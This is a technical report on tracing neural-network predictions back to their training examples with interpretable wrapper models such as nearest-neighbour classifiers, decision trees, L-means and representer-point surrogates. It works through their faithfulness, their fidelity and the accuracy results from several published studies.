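# Attributing a model's predictions to training data with interpretable wrapper models

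## Tracing a prediction to training examples, and what a wrapper model is

Training data attribution traces a machine-learning model's output back to the examples the model learned from. Developers use it to find mislabelled or misleading data, and people who object to an automated decision can use it to contest the data behind that decision. Neural networks, which underlie most current systems for text and images, do not provide this trace by themselves. One way to get it is to attach a wrapper model. This is a transparent model, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier or a decision tree, that uses the trained network's internal features and whose outputs can be traced to particular training examples.

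ToxiGen is a dataset of English statements that the language model GPT-3 generated and human raters scored for toxicity. One statement, labelled "harmful", says roughly that government has no business helping people who cannot help themselves. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) gave this statement to several transparent classifiers, all using features from one language model, DeBERTa-large. A decision tree classified it as harmful, and the closest training example behind that decision was a statement that services for unproductive people are a waste of money. A nearest-neighbour classifier classified it as benign, although the closest training example it found, which denies that society owes support to those who cannot provide for themselves, was labelled "harmful".

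Suppose a person had posted the sentence, a moderation system had removed it, and the author asked which training examples were responsible. The request is ambiguous between three questions:

- Which training examples did the deciding model consult?
- Which examples would have to leave the training set for the decision to change?
- Which examples resemble the sentence?

One list of training examples may not answer all of these questions, as a nearest-neighbour classifier shows. The classifier stores its training examples and gives a new input the majority label among the k closest. Su and colleagues used k = 5 in their 2023 experiments, so five examples determined each prediction. But when they deleted ToxiGen training examples that shared the predicted label, nearest first, until the prediction changed, the median number of deletions was 211, out of a training set of 6,980. Once the five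 nearest are gone, the next five determine the prediction, and in a region where almost every example has the same label, the result stays the same.

The training examples that most resemble an input may also differ from those whose removal would most change the prediction. *RelatIF* (2020) compares nearest neighbours with the examples ranked highest by influence functions, which estimate from gradients and curvature how a prediction would change if a training example had more or less weight. The two lists overlapped by 1.3 to 2.7% for a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, and by 0.67 to 1.24% for a convolutional network. In another experiment, a network guessed the language of origin of names from their letters. For one Russian name, the top examples by influence were all Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese ones, presumably because examples that a network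 gets wrong have a large effect on its weights. These names did not look like the test name. Influence estimates can be wrong, so the small overlap does not show which list is the better guide to the effect of removal. But presenting similar examples as causes of a prediction requires separate evidence. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) nevertheless counts similarity between a model's representations among the ways to estimate influence.

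### Why a network cannot name its sources

The training set is the collection of examples, each with its correct label, that developers use to fit a model. A neural network classifier works in two stages. First, the encoder, usually everything before the last layer, turns an input into a feature vector, which is a list of numbers. For a sentence, DeBERTa produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and Su and colleagues average these into one vector for the whole sentence. Feature vectors can be short; the classifier in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) uses vectors of only 32 numbers.

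The output layer takes over from there. It holds one weight vector $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$ for each class $c$. From the feature vector $h$ it computes a raw score per class, the logit $z_c$, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}$$

With a logit of 2 for "toxic" and 0 for "benign", the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. This is the formula of multinomial logistic regression, an old and simple method that Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues use by itself to classify faults in steel plates in *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*. Most of the network's complexity is in the encoder, so the feature vector is a convenient place to attach something else.

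No training example appears anywhere in the calculation. It needs the input and the weights, and a developer could delete the whole training set without changing a single output. The examples had their effect earlier, when training searched for the weights $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss, that is, the lowest average penalty for wrong answers:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

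All N examples enter the average, so all of them influence the final predictor, as Bacha and George point out. In practice, training takes a small batch of examples, computes which way each weight should move to reduce the loss on that batch, moves the weights slightly, and goes on to the next batch. Each step starts from weights that earlier batches have shifted, and later steps may reinforce or undo its changes. The final weights are the totals of these changes, with no record of which example contributed what.

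Some models do permit an exact account. Bacha and George work through ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty λ on large weights, where a closed formula splits any prediction into one term per training example:

$$f(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad s_i = y_i \, x_i^\top M^{-1} u, \qquad M = \lambda I + X^\top X$$

Here $X$ is the table of all training inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix, $u$ is the test input, and each term $s_i$ is an attribution score, which measures how much one example counts for or against the output. In the toy case, the inputs have two coordinates and the correct answer is their sum. Every training input lies on the first axis except one, $(0, c)$. For a test input $(0, t)$, this exception receives the score $tc^2/(c^2+\lambda)$, which is the entire prediction, and all the others receive zero. Deleting that example would reduce the prediction to zero. It is also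 the only example on the same axis as the test input, so all three questions have the same answer here. There is no comparable formula for a deep network, because the training examples determine its features as well as the weights applied to them.

### Two roles for a wrapper

A wrapper model leaves the encoder unchanged. Its builder runs every training example through the encoder once, stores the feature vectors with their labels, and fits a transparent model to them. For a new input, the encoder computes a feature vector, and the transparent model uses it to make a prediction that someone can trace back to stored examples.

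The meaning of an attribution depends on whether people act on the wrapper's output or the network's. A replacement wrapper makes the prediction itself, in place of the network's output layer, so its builder can claim to show which examples produced the wrapper's decision. The "wrapper boxes" of Su and colleagues are replacements. A surrogate wrapper reproduces the network's outputs, but people still use the network's own outputs. Its builder can claim to describe the network only to the extent that tests show the two match.

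The same fitted decision tree can either make the moderation decision or only explain it. If the moderation system acts on the tree, then the training examples in the sentence's leaf (the group at the end of its path through the tree) are a real answer to the author's complaint. If the system acts on DeBERTa's own output layer and the tree is run alongside to provide an explanation, the same examples describe a calculation that played no part in the removal. Su and colleagues state explicitly that their explanations concern the wrapper's inference, not the original model's.

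An older literature on case-based reasoning, which solves new problems by retrieving similar past ones, makes much the same distinction. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) use the word "twin" for a system in which a network makes predictions and a separate case-based module, working on the same dataset, explains them. In their example, a network estimates house prices, and the case-based module uses the network's weighting of features such as size and location to retrieve the most similar past sales. They distinguish twins from pipelines, in which a network supplies features or weights and the case-based module makes the prediction. Of the 90 papers they read in full, 34 described twins, covering 21 distinct systems, and the rest tended to describe pipelines.

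A further limit applies in either role. The encoder also learned its features from the training set, often from the same examples that the wrapper later uses. When Su and colleagues deleted their median of 211 examples, they did not retrain the encoder, which had already trained on all 211. Their count therefore applies to the wrapper's decision with the features held fixed. Finding out what would have happened if the network had never seen those examples would take much more computation. Anyone judging an attribution has to ask which model it is faithful to, and which stage of that model's training.

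Explaining a network through its hidden activations goes back at least to *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues, 1999), which proposed using a trained model to measure the distance between cases. As Keane and Kenny describe it, the network predicted deaths from pneumonia. To explain a prediction for a new patient, the method compared the patient's hidden-layer activations with those of every training patient and returned the closest by Euclidean distance. The method also covers decision trees, where the natural counterpart is to treat cases that land in the same leaf as similar. Su and colleagues describe the 1999 paper as feeding hidden activations to nearest neighbours and decision trees, but its abstract presents the tree as a second kind of model to be explained. The network still made the predictions, so the method is a surrogate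 in this report's terms. The paper gave no detailed results and no trials with users.

A Korean group, Shin and Park, developed a related system in the same year. They weighted the input features instead of using hidden activations. Each feature's weight was based on how much the network's output changed, on average across the training set, when that feature was set to zero. Later deep learning researchers mostly cite the American version. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) credits Caruana and colleagues with explanation by example and describes the now-common form, a search for the k nearest neighbours among hidden-layer activations.

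### Faithfulness, fidelity and completeness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. Testing whether people perform better with explanations doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better because the highlights would help them spot errors, even though the highlights reflect nothing about how the model decided.

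Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against assuming that a model is faithful because it is called "inherently" interpretable, and wrappers should be checked for the same reason. Five nearest neighbours are easy to check, because anyone can recount the votes. A decision tree is harder. The examples in a leaf determine its label, but examples outside the leaf helped determine the splits that sent the sentence there. A list of the leaf's examples is therefore faithful to the vote but doesn't explain how the splits were chosen. Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be almost unattainable in general and prefer to measure it by degree, for particular tasks or regions of the input space.

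Fidelity, a narrower property, measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the original model's. For class labels, it can simply be the share of test inputs on which the two agree. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) reports this share for the single nearest neighbour in a network's last layer. It was close to 1 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 0.9 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, so the neighbour's label contradicted the prediction it was supposed to explain for roughly one photograph in ten. Agreement was lower for neighbours found in earlier layers. Equal accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. Two toxicity classifiers that are each right on 83% of sentences can disagree on as many as 34% of them if their mistakes fall on different sentences.

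High fidelity does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They cite Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models that mimic an original model's decisions but yield different explanations. Low fidelity is more informative, since a surrogate that gives a different answer from the network cannot be describing how the network reached its own. Terminology varies in the literature, and Su and colleagues, for instance, use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness.

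An explanation is complete if it shows every example the wrapper used for the prediction. Su and colleagues, who take the notion from Gu and colleagues, write this as m = n, where n is the number of examples the wrapper uses and m is the number the explanation shows. Showing fewer makes the explanation shorter but less faithful, and the sentence about government services shows how this can mislead. The nearest-neighbour classifier called that sentence benign on the votes of five examples, so at least three of them must have been labelled "benign", but the only one shown had a different label.

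## Replacing the output layer with a model that consults training examples

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Interpretable by Design*, another version of their wrapper-box paper, build a replacement wrapper for text in six steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on the task, adjusting the weights in all its layers.
2. Run every training example through the finished network again and keep the token vectors from the layer just before the output layer.
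3. Average the token vectors, so that each example has one feature vector.
4. Store the feature vectors together with their labels and texts.
5. Fit a transparent model to the stored vectors and labels.
6. For a new input, compute the feature vector in the same way, let the transparent model predict, and read off the training examples that determined the answer.

The last step depends on which transparent model is used. Su and colleagues tried k-nearest neighbours, a decision tree and a clustering method they call L-means.

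### How each wrapper decides

Suppose the ten training examples nearest to a sentence have the labels T T B T T B T B B B, from nearest to furthest, where T is toxic and B is benign. With k = 5, the nearest-neighbour wrapper returns "toxic" by four votes to one. A complete explanation shows all five examples, including the benign one. Every other training example affected the result only by being further away. The label would be the same with k = 3 (two votes to one), k = 7 (five to two) or k = 9 (five to four), but k = 10 gives a tie. The four-to-one vote therefore makes the decision look safer than the ten nearest examples do, since half of them are benign.

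A decision tree compares one coordinate of the feature vector with a threshold at each step until it reaches a leaf, then predicts the majority label of the training examples in that leaf. For ToxiGen, Su and colleagues allowed at most three comparisons and required at least 20 examples per leaf. This gives at most eight leaves, so each holds at least 872 of the 6,980 training examples on average. The ten neighbours above do not determine the tree's prediction, because two vectors that are close overall can lie on opposite sides of a threshold.

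L-means starts with k-means clustering, using as many clusters as there are classes. K-means assigns each training example to the nearest of L centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. It ignores the labels while doing this. Afterwards each cluster takes the majority label of its members, and a new input takes the label of the nearest centre. With two centres $c_T$ and $c_B$, the wrapper predicts "toxic" when

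$$\|h - c_T\|^2 < \|h - c_B\|^2, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad 2\,h\cdot(c_T - c_B) > \|c_T\|^2 - \|c_B\|^2$$

The right-hand form is a weighted sum of the features compared with a constant, just like the network's own output layer for two classes. This similarity makes it less surprising that such a crude method does nearly as well as the network.

Each centre in L-means is an average of all the training examples in its cluster, although Su and colleagues find it remarkable that the method reduces the whole training set to two or three examples. With DeBERTa's features, one ToxiGen cluster has 5,154 benign and 26 toxic examples, and the other has 1,671 toxic and 129 benign. A complete list of the training examples behind a "toxic" prediction therefore has 1,800 entries, and the list is the same for every sentence that the wrapper labels toxic. The explanation is faithful, but someone whose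 post was removed would learn almost nothing about that post from it.

Once fitted, the tree and L-means can predict without the training set, as a neural network can. The examples need to be kept only so that people can inspect them. The advantage over the network is that people can recover exactly which examples belong to each leaf or cluster and recount the votes that gave it its label.

### Accuracy against the original models

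Su and colleagues compared the wrappers with three original language models, BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, on two tasks. ToxiGen, the toxicity dataset, has 940 test statements. e-SNLI has about 549,000 training and 9,824 test sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives their 2023 results, and its wrapper columns give the change from the original model in percentage points. Precision is the share of statements flagged as harmful that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful statements that the classifier flags.

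| Measure | Original model | Its score (%) | k-NN | Tree | L-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen accuracy | BART | 80.85 | +0.74 | +0.32 | −0.96 |
| | DeBERTa | 82.77 | +0.96 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| | Flan-T5 | 81.38 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| ToxiGen precision | BART | 67.69 | +3.10 | +5.08 | −2.01 |
| | DeBERTa | 70.47 | +5.02 | +5.62 | +0.65 |
| | Flan-T5 | 72.43 | −0.71 | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| ToxiGen recall | BART | 70.07 | −3.52 | −9.86 | 0.00 |
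| | DeBERTa | 73.94 | −5.63 | −11.87 | −4.58 |
| | Flan-T5 | 61.97 | +1.41 | −1.05 | −1.06 |
| e-SNLI accuracy | BART | 90.28 | +0.11 | −0.92 | −2.82 |
| | DeBERTa | 91.75 | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.84 |
| | Flan-T5 | 90.85 | −0.62 | +0.01 | −0.12 |

Accuracy barely changes on ToxiGen, but a classifier that labeled every test statement benign would score about 70%, so recall is more informative. Replacing DeBERTa's output layer with a tree makes the classifier miss about 34 more of the 284 harmful test statements (a total inferred from the published percentages).

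The paper's text reports significant differences out of 48 comparisons per dataset (three models, four wrappers and four measures), but its tables show only three wrappers, which makes 36 comparisons. In the table of p-values, 7 of the 36 ToxiGen comparisons (19%) fall below 0.05, while the text reports 6 of 48 (12.5%). Of these seven, three are gains in precision and four are losses in recall. On e-SNLI, 13 of 36 comparisons (36%) fall below 0.05, and all are losses. Flan-T5 shows no significant difference on either dataset.

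Even the corrected ToxiGen count is uncertain. The published p-values for precision and recall match a calculation that uses all 940 statements as the sample, but recall concerns only the 284 harmful statements and precision only those that a classifier called harmful. With these smaller samples, the same test leaves two significant differences, the tree's recall losses with BART and with DeBERTa. A paired test would suit the data better because both classifiers judge the same statements, and it might make some of the other differences significant again. The results also come from single runs with one random seed.

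Su and colleagues argue that users would rarely notice such differences. They cite a rule of thumb from Karen Spärck Jones, a researcher in information retrieval, that improvements of 5% are noticeable and those of 10% are material. If the rule also applies to losses, the tree's loss of 11.87 points is material.

The tree may not be the main cause of the lost recall. Su and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, the same kind of model as the output layer, to DeBERTa's features, and it lost 9.86 points of recall while gaining 4.12 of precision. Most of the loss therefore occurs even without a model that consults examples. The cause could be averaging the token vectors, or refitting on features of examples that the encoder had already learned to separate. Higher precision with lower recall suggests that the boundary has shifted so that more sentences are classified as benign. A builder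 could shift it back, for instance by calling a sentence toxic on two votes out of five, though this would lower precision somewhat.

### Neighbours at every layer, or only in doubtful cases

Nearest-neighbour wrappers for deep networks are older than wrapper boxes. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search for neighbours at every layer of an image classifier. For each possible label j, they count the neighbours, across all layers, that have some other label. They call this count the nonconformity of the input x with label j:

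$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\big|$$

Here $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of neighbours' labels at layer λ. The method then compares the count $\alpha(x,j)$ with the counts for a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training. The score $p_j(x)$ is the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity with their own correct labels is at least $\alpha(x,j)$, and the method predicts the label with the highest score.

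Suppose a toxicity classifier has three layers, and an input's five neighbours in each layer include two, three and four toxic examples respectively. The nonconformity of "toxic" is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and that of "benign" is 9. If 150 of 750 calibration examples score 6 or more and 15 score 9 or more, then $p$ is 0.20 for toxic and 0.02 for benign. The method returns "toxic" with a confidence of 0.98 (one minus the runner-up's $p$) and a credibility of 0.20 (the returned label's $p$). Confidence is high because "benign" has little support, but credibility is low because four-fifths of the calibration examples had more agreement among their neighbours than this input.

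The calibration set has little effect on the predicted label. A label with lower nonconformity never gets a lower score, so, except in ties, the model predicts the most common label among the neighbours pooled across layers. Those neighbours are the examples to show as the basis for the prediction, and the calibration examples affect the two scores attached to it.

In the 2018 experiments, with k = 75, the method's accuracy was within 0.3 points of the network's on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Papernot and McDaniel were mainly interested in inputs unlike the training data. On images that had been rotated or transformed in other ways, and on classes absent from training, average credibility was below 10%, while the network's confidence was between 20% and 50%. In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) applied the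 method to six text classification tasks and found no loss of accuracy.

The method attributes each prediction to a long list of training examples. Using 75 neighbours from each of three layers gives up to 225 examples, and those from the early layers share low-level features with the input, such as shapes and colours. The method also requires storing the outputs of every layer for each training example, which can mean tens of thousands of numbers per example for the first layers.

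Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, use one layer and bring in the neighbours only when the network is unsure. If the network's highest class probability exceeds a threshold τ, its own answer stands. Otherwise the k nearest training examples vote, with weights that fall off with squared distance $d_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i/T}}{\sum_{j \in K} e^{-d_j/T}}$$

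K is the set of neighbours, and the temperature T controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. If the five nearest examples above had squared distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and T were 1, the nearest would have 64% of the vote. The benign example in third place would have 9%, compared with 20% in a plain vote.

The gains in 2020 were mostly small. On a sample of SNLI, the dataset e-SNLI builds on, BERT's accuracy rose from 75.7 to 75.8%. RoBERTa, a related model, improved from 44.4 to 47.9% on ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models.

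The neighbours' vote replaces the network's output only for inputs below the threshold τ. For an input above it, the wrapper can still list the neighbours, but their vote did not affect the prediction. The threshold varied a great deal; for BERT, it was 0.74 on the SNLI sample and 0.95 on ANLI. Anyone presenting the neighbours as the grounds for a decision would therefore have to record which side of τ each input fell on.

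### Prototypes for trained agents

A wrapper can also compare inputs with a few chosen examples, called prototypes, instead of searching the whole training set. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, built such a wrapper, PW-Net, for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). People choose the prototypes, such as a state of a driving game where the right action is to steer left.

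Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, describe how the wrapper computes an action. The agent's encoder turns the current state into a vector z. For each action i and each of its prototypes j, a separate linear layer converts z into $z_{i,j}$, and the wrapper compares the result with the prototype $p_{i,j}$:

$$\text{sim}(z_{i,j},p_{i,j}) = \log\frac{\|z_{i,j}-p_{i,j}\|^2+1}{\|z_{i,j}-p_{i,j}\|^2+\varepsilon}, \qquad a'_i=\sum_j W'_{i,j}\,\text{sim}(z_{i,j},p_{i,j})$$

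With a very small ε, the similarity is about 0.69 at a distance of 1 and 0.11 at a distance of 3, so only nearby prototypes have much influence. People also set the weights $W'$ by hand. Training adjusts only the linear layers to reproduce the original agent's actions. PW-Net thus learns by imitating the agent, as a surrogate does, and then acts in its place as a replacement wrapper.

Kenny and colleagues found that PW-Net performed as well as the original agent. In a 2023 rerun by Borzillo and colleagues, it matched the agent in a car-racing game (an average reward of 218.57 against 218.41) but scored lower in the video game Pong (10.72 against 11.94), where it chose the same action as the agent about 89% of the time. Their results also suggest that prototypes need not be picked by hand, though learned ones can perform badly. A variant that learned its prototypes and weights, and had one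 shared linear layer, averaged only 112.05 in the racing game. Borzillo and colleagues' own design, which learns its prototypes starting from clusters of states in which the agent took a given action, averaged 219.35 in the racing game and 13.03 in Pong.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, choose the prototypes before training the wrapper. They first train a small network to pull states with similar actions together and push others apart, while preserving the local geometry of the encoder's features. This stage also learns one reference vector per class of action. They replace each reference vector with the nearest real state, freeze these states as prototypes, and then train PW-Net. They report that the method performs about as well as existing PW-Nets in preliminary experiments. They reject the simpler option of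 using the class average because outliers distort it and because a class with several distinct groups may have an average that resembles none of them. The same objection applies to the centres of L-means.

In this design, the prototypes come from states recorded while the trained agent runs in its environment. They are training examples for the wrapper, and the agent may never have seen them during its own training. A viewer who thinks a prototype taught the agent to steer left is attributing the action to the wrong model's training data. The wrapper's output also depends on all the recorded states, because the linear layers are fitted to them, but the explanation shows only a handful.

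### Choices that change who the neighbours are

The choice of layer matters a good deal. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) reports that, on colour photographs, agreement between the nearest neighbour and the network was 33% in the first layer, 76% after the main blocks, and roughly 90% in the last layer. On handwritten digits, agreement was already 96% in the first layer, so an easy dataset is a poor test of the choice of layer. Rajani and colleagues also found the last layer best for BERT and RoBERTa. They got better results with the vector of the special marker at the start of the input than with an average over tokens, which Su and colleagues use.

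The choice of distance measure can change which of two neighbours is closer. For a test vector (1, 0) and stored vectors (3, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, ranks the first stored vector closer (1 against 0.8), while Euclidean distance ranks the second closer (0.63 against 2). In a classifier, a longer vector in the same direction generally means a more confident prediction (ignoring the constants in the output layer), so the network's predictions for Euclidean neighbours tend to match in confidence as well as in class. Papernot and McDaniel use cosine similarity. Su and colleagues use Euclidean distance, and Rajani and colleagues use squared Euclidean distance after rescaling each coordinate to a common spread, so that no single coordinate dominates.

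Exact search is slow on large collections, so Papernot and McDaniel use hashing to find a list of likely neighbours and search only within that list. The examples used in the vote may therefore not be the true nearest ones, so an explanation has to use the same search results as the prediction.

Su and colleagues found similar results with k set to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, with and without distance weights. A much larger k would favour the majority class. ToxiGen's training set has about three benign statements for every toxic one, so if k covered the whole set, every prediction would be benign. A shallow decision tree has leaves with hundreds of examples, too many to read. Each further level can halve the number of examples in a leaf, but the label then depends on fewer votes, and there is another threshold that the leaf's examples do not explain. Su and colleagues chose a depth of three to avoid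 overfitting and did not tune it.

### When features collapse within a class

The encoder learned its features in order to separate the classes, and nothing in that goal requires it to keep different members of a class apart. The gradient of the loss shows why. For a toxic training example in a two-class network with output weights $w_T$ and $w_B$, the loss changes with the feature vector h as

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = -(1-p_T)\,(w_T - w_B)$$

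For every toxic sentence, training reduces the loss by moving h in the same direction, $w_T - w_B$, whether the sentence insults immigrants or disabled people. Only the size of the movement differs, and it shrinks as the predicted probability $p_T$ approaches 1.

In the extreme case, all toxic training examples would have the same feature vector. A nearest-neighbour wrapper would still classify well, but it would choose its five neighbours arbitrarily from thousands of tied examples. The explanation would be faithful and complete, but any other five toxic sentences from the training set would explain the prediction equally well.

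Su and colleagues' features show part of this pattern. In DeBERTa's ToxiGen features, a single direction accounts for almost half of all variation, and the toxic and benign clusters separate mainly along it. By the cluster counts given earlier, 97.8% of the training examples fall in the cluster of their own label, but L-means classifies only 82.2% of test statements correctly. The training examples are sorted much more neatly than new sentences, presumably because the encoder has already fitted the training labels. A unanimous vote among neighbours may therefore make a case look clearer than it is.

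The nearest training examples vary in how closely they resemble the input. For a ToxiGen statement that mentally disabled people deserve the same respect as anyone else, the nearest example is nearly a paraphrase. For an e-SNLI pair about two women holding takeaway packages, the nearest example is about two boys showing their blue tongues. Both e-SNLI pairs have the label "entailment", and in both the second sentence repeats part of the first. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that neighbours require the same kind of reasoning as the input. It could equally mean that the features retain little besides the label, and a few selected pairs are not enough to tell which reading is right.

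Rajani and colleagues offer better evidence that neighbours can be informative. BERT, trained on 1,666 SNLI pairs, wrongly predicted contradiction for a pair about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt. Its four nearest neighbours were all contradictions that mentioned colours, and a separate method that scores individual words confirmed that BERT was relying on the colour words. A random set of contradictions would have been much less likely to reveal this false association.

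A builder can check for collapse by comparing the distance to the fifth neighbour with the distance to a random example of the same class. If the two are about equal, the ranking carries little information. People can also check by eye, by comparing the neighbours with random examples that have the same label. Inspecting the numbers in the vectors can't replace these checks, because neighbours in high-dimensional spaces may be too complex for people to interpret directly (*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, 2025).

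### Neighbours by logit in large language models

Su and colleagues also tried four instruction-tuned language models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They did not fine-tune these models, and wrappers fitted directly to the averaged features sometimes performed much worse, especially L-means. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression to the features and gave the wrappers its logits (the raw class scores) instead of the feature vectors.

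With two classes, the regression reduces each sentence to one number, $z = w \cdot h + b$, so a "neighbour" becomes a training example with nearly the same score. The distance between two sentences is $|w\cdot(h-h_i)|$, which ignores any difference at right angles to w. Suppose the features had two coordinates, hostility and topic, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0. A test sentence at (1, 5) has a logit of 1, training sentence A at (1.1, −5) has 1.1, and training sentence B at (1.5, 5) has 1.5. A is the nearest neighbour, although it is about a different subject and is 20 times further than B from the test sentence in the original features. This method therefore causes collapse within a class by construction, and the collapse is more thorough than any in the fine-tuned features.

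The other wrappers also lose most of what distinguishes them when the input is a single number. A tree can only split the number line into intervals, and L-means splits it once, halfway between two centres. Each wrapper mainly adjusts the regression's threshold.

The list of neighbours also omits the examples that determined w. Fitting the regression uses every training example, and w determines which examples count as close. Suppose a different training set had given w = (1, 0.2). The test sentence would then score 2, A would score 0.1 and B would score 2.5, making B the nearest neighbour. So training examples that never appear in an explanation can determine whether the reader sees A or B. Recounting the votes checks only the last step of the calculation, not how the regression produced w. But a regression takes little compute to refit, much less than a fine-tuned encoder, so this dependence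 would be easier to measure.

Su and colleagues conclude that the wrappers strongly outperform the language models, but they compared the wrappers with zero-shot answers. The language models received an instruction to reply with a class number and no labelled examples, while the regression and the wrappers learned from thousands. On ToxiGen, L-means raised Llama 2's accuracy from 61.17% to 82.23%, but three of the four zero-shot models had scored below the 70% they would have got by calling everything benign. Llama 3 and Mistral had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, without any wrapper. Llama 3 scored 65.81 alone and at most 61.27 with a wrapper, and Mistral scored 64.50 alone and at most 63.90 with one. The wrappers reduced Mistral's recall from 94.37% to between 59 and 62%.

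The logistic regression by itself would have been a fairer baseline because it had the same labels and features, but the appendix does not report its accuracy. The fine-tuned models offer a rough alternative. On e-SNLI, the best wrapper on a large language model was a tree that used Mistral's features and a training sample of 10,000 pairs, and it reached 81.94% accuracy. A tree on fine-tuned DeBERTa, which had the full training set, reached 91.93%.

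## Imitating the network with a weighted sum over training examples

The wrappers in the previous section take over the decision, and some of them miss harmful statements that the network would have caught. A developer who wants to keep the network's own decisions can fit a surrogate instead. The usual design approximates the network's logit for a class by a sum with one term per training example:

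$$z_c(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ic}\, k(x_i, x)$$

The weight $a_{ic}$ is how much training example i counts for or against class c, whatever the input. The kernel k measures the similarity of two inputs as an inner product of their features. Multiplying the weight by the similarity between example i and the input gives the example's attribution score. A reader can sort the scores, look at the top examples and check that the scores add up to the surrogate's output, which may differ from the network's.

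### An exact sum for a refitted output layer

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, get such a sum by leaving the encoder alone and training the output layer again with a penalty on large weights. Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024), in *DualXDA*, summarise the method, and the central result takes only a few lines to derive. Let $h_i$ be the feature vector of training example i, with a 1 appended so that the constant $b_c$ becomes part of $w_c$. The refitted layer minimises the average loss plus the penalty:

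$$L(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_c \|w_c\|^2, \qquad z_{ic} = w_c \cdot h_i$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight vector is zero. Solving that equation for $w_c$ gives a weighted sum of training feature vectors:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{ic}}\, h_i + 2\lambda w_c = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_c = \sum_i a_{ic}\, h_i, \qquad a_{ic} = -\frac{1}{2\lambda N}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{ic}}$$

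The logit for a new input with feature vector h is therefore

$$w_c \cdot h = \sum_i a_{ic}\,(h_i \cdot h)$$

so the kernel is the inner product of last-layer features. With softmax and the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's weight for its own class is $(1-p_{ic})/(2\lambda N)$, and its weight for any other class is $-p_{ic}/(2\lambda N)$. A toxic training sentence to which the refitted layer gives a probability of 0.5 has 50 times the weight of one at 0.99. The heavy examples are the ones the layer finds difficult, much as in the influence rankings of Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese.

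Suppose only three training examples have weights worth mentioning for the class "toxic":

| Training example | Label | Weight | Similarity to the input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | toxic | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| B | benign | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.50 |
| C | toxic | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Logit | | | | 1.25 |

With two classes, the weights for "benign" are the "toxic" weights with the signs reversed, so the benign logit is −1.25 and the probability of "toxic" is about 0.92. Example A contributes the most because it has a large weight and is similar to the input. Without A's contribution of 1.60, and with the other weights fixed, the toxic logit would be 1.25 − 1.60 = −0.35 and the sentence would be classified as benign. Deleting A and refitting the layer would also change the weights of B and C, so the effect of removing A can be quite different from its contribution to the present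 output.

The derivation depends on the penalty. With λ = 0, $w_c$ drops out of the equation and there is nothing to solve for. It also depends on convergence. If training stops while a gradient $g_c$ remains, the exact expression is

$$w_c = \sum_i a_{ic}\, h_i + \frac{g_c}{2\lambda}$$

and the last term belongs to no training example. A penalty of 0.001 multiplies the leftover gradient by 500, so a weak penalty demands very thorough training.

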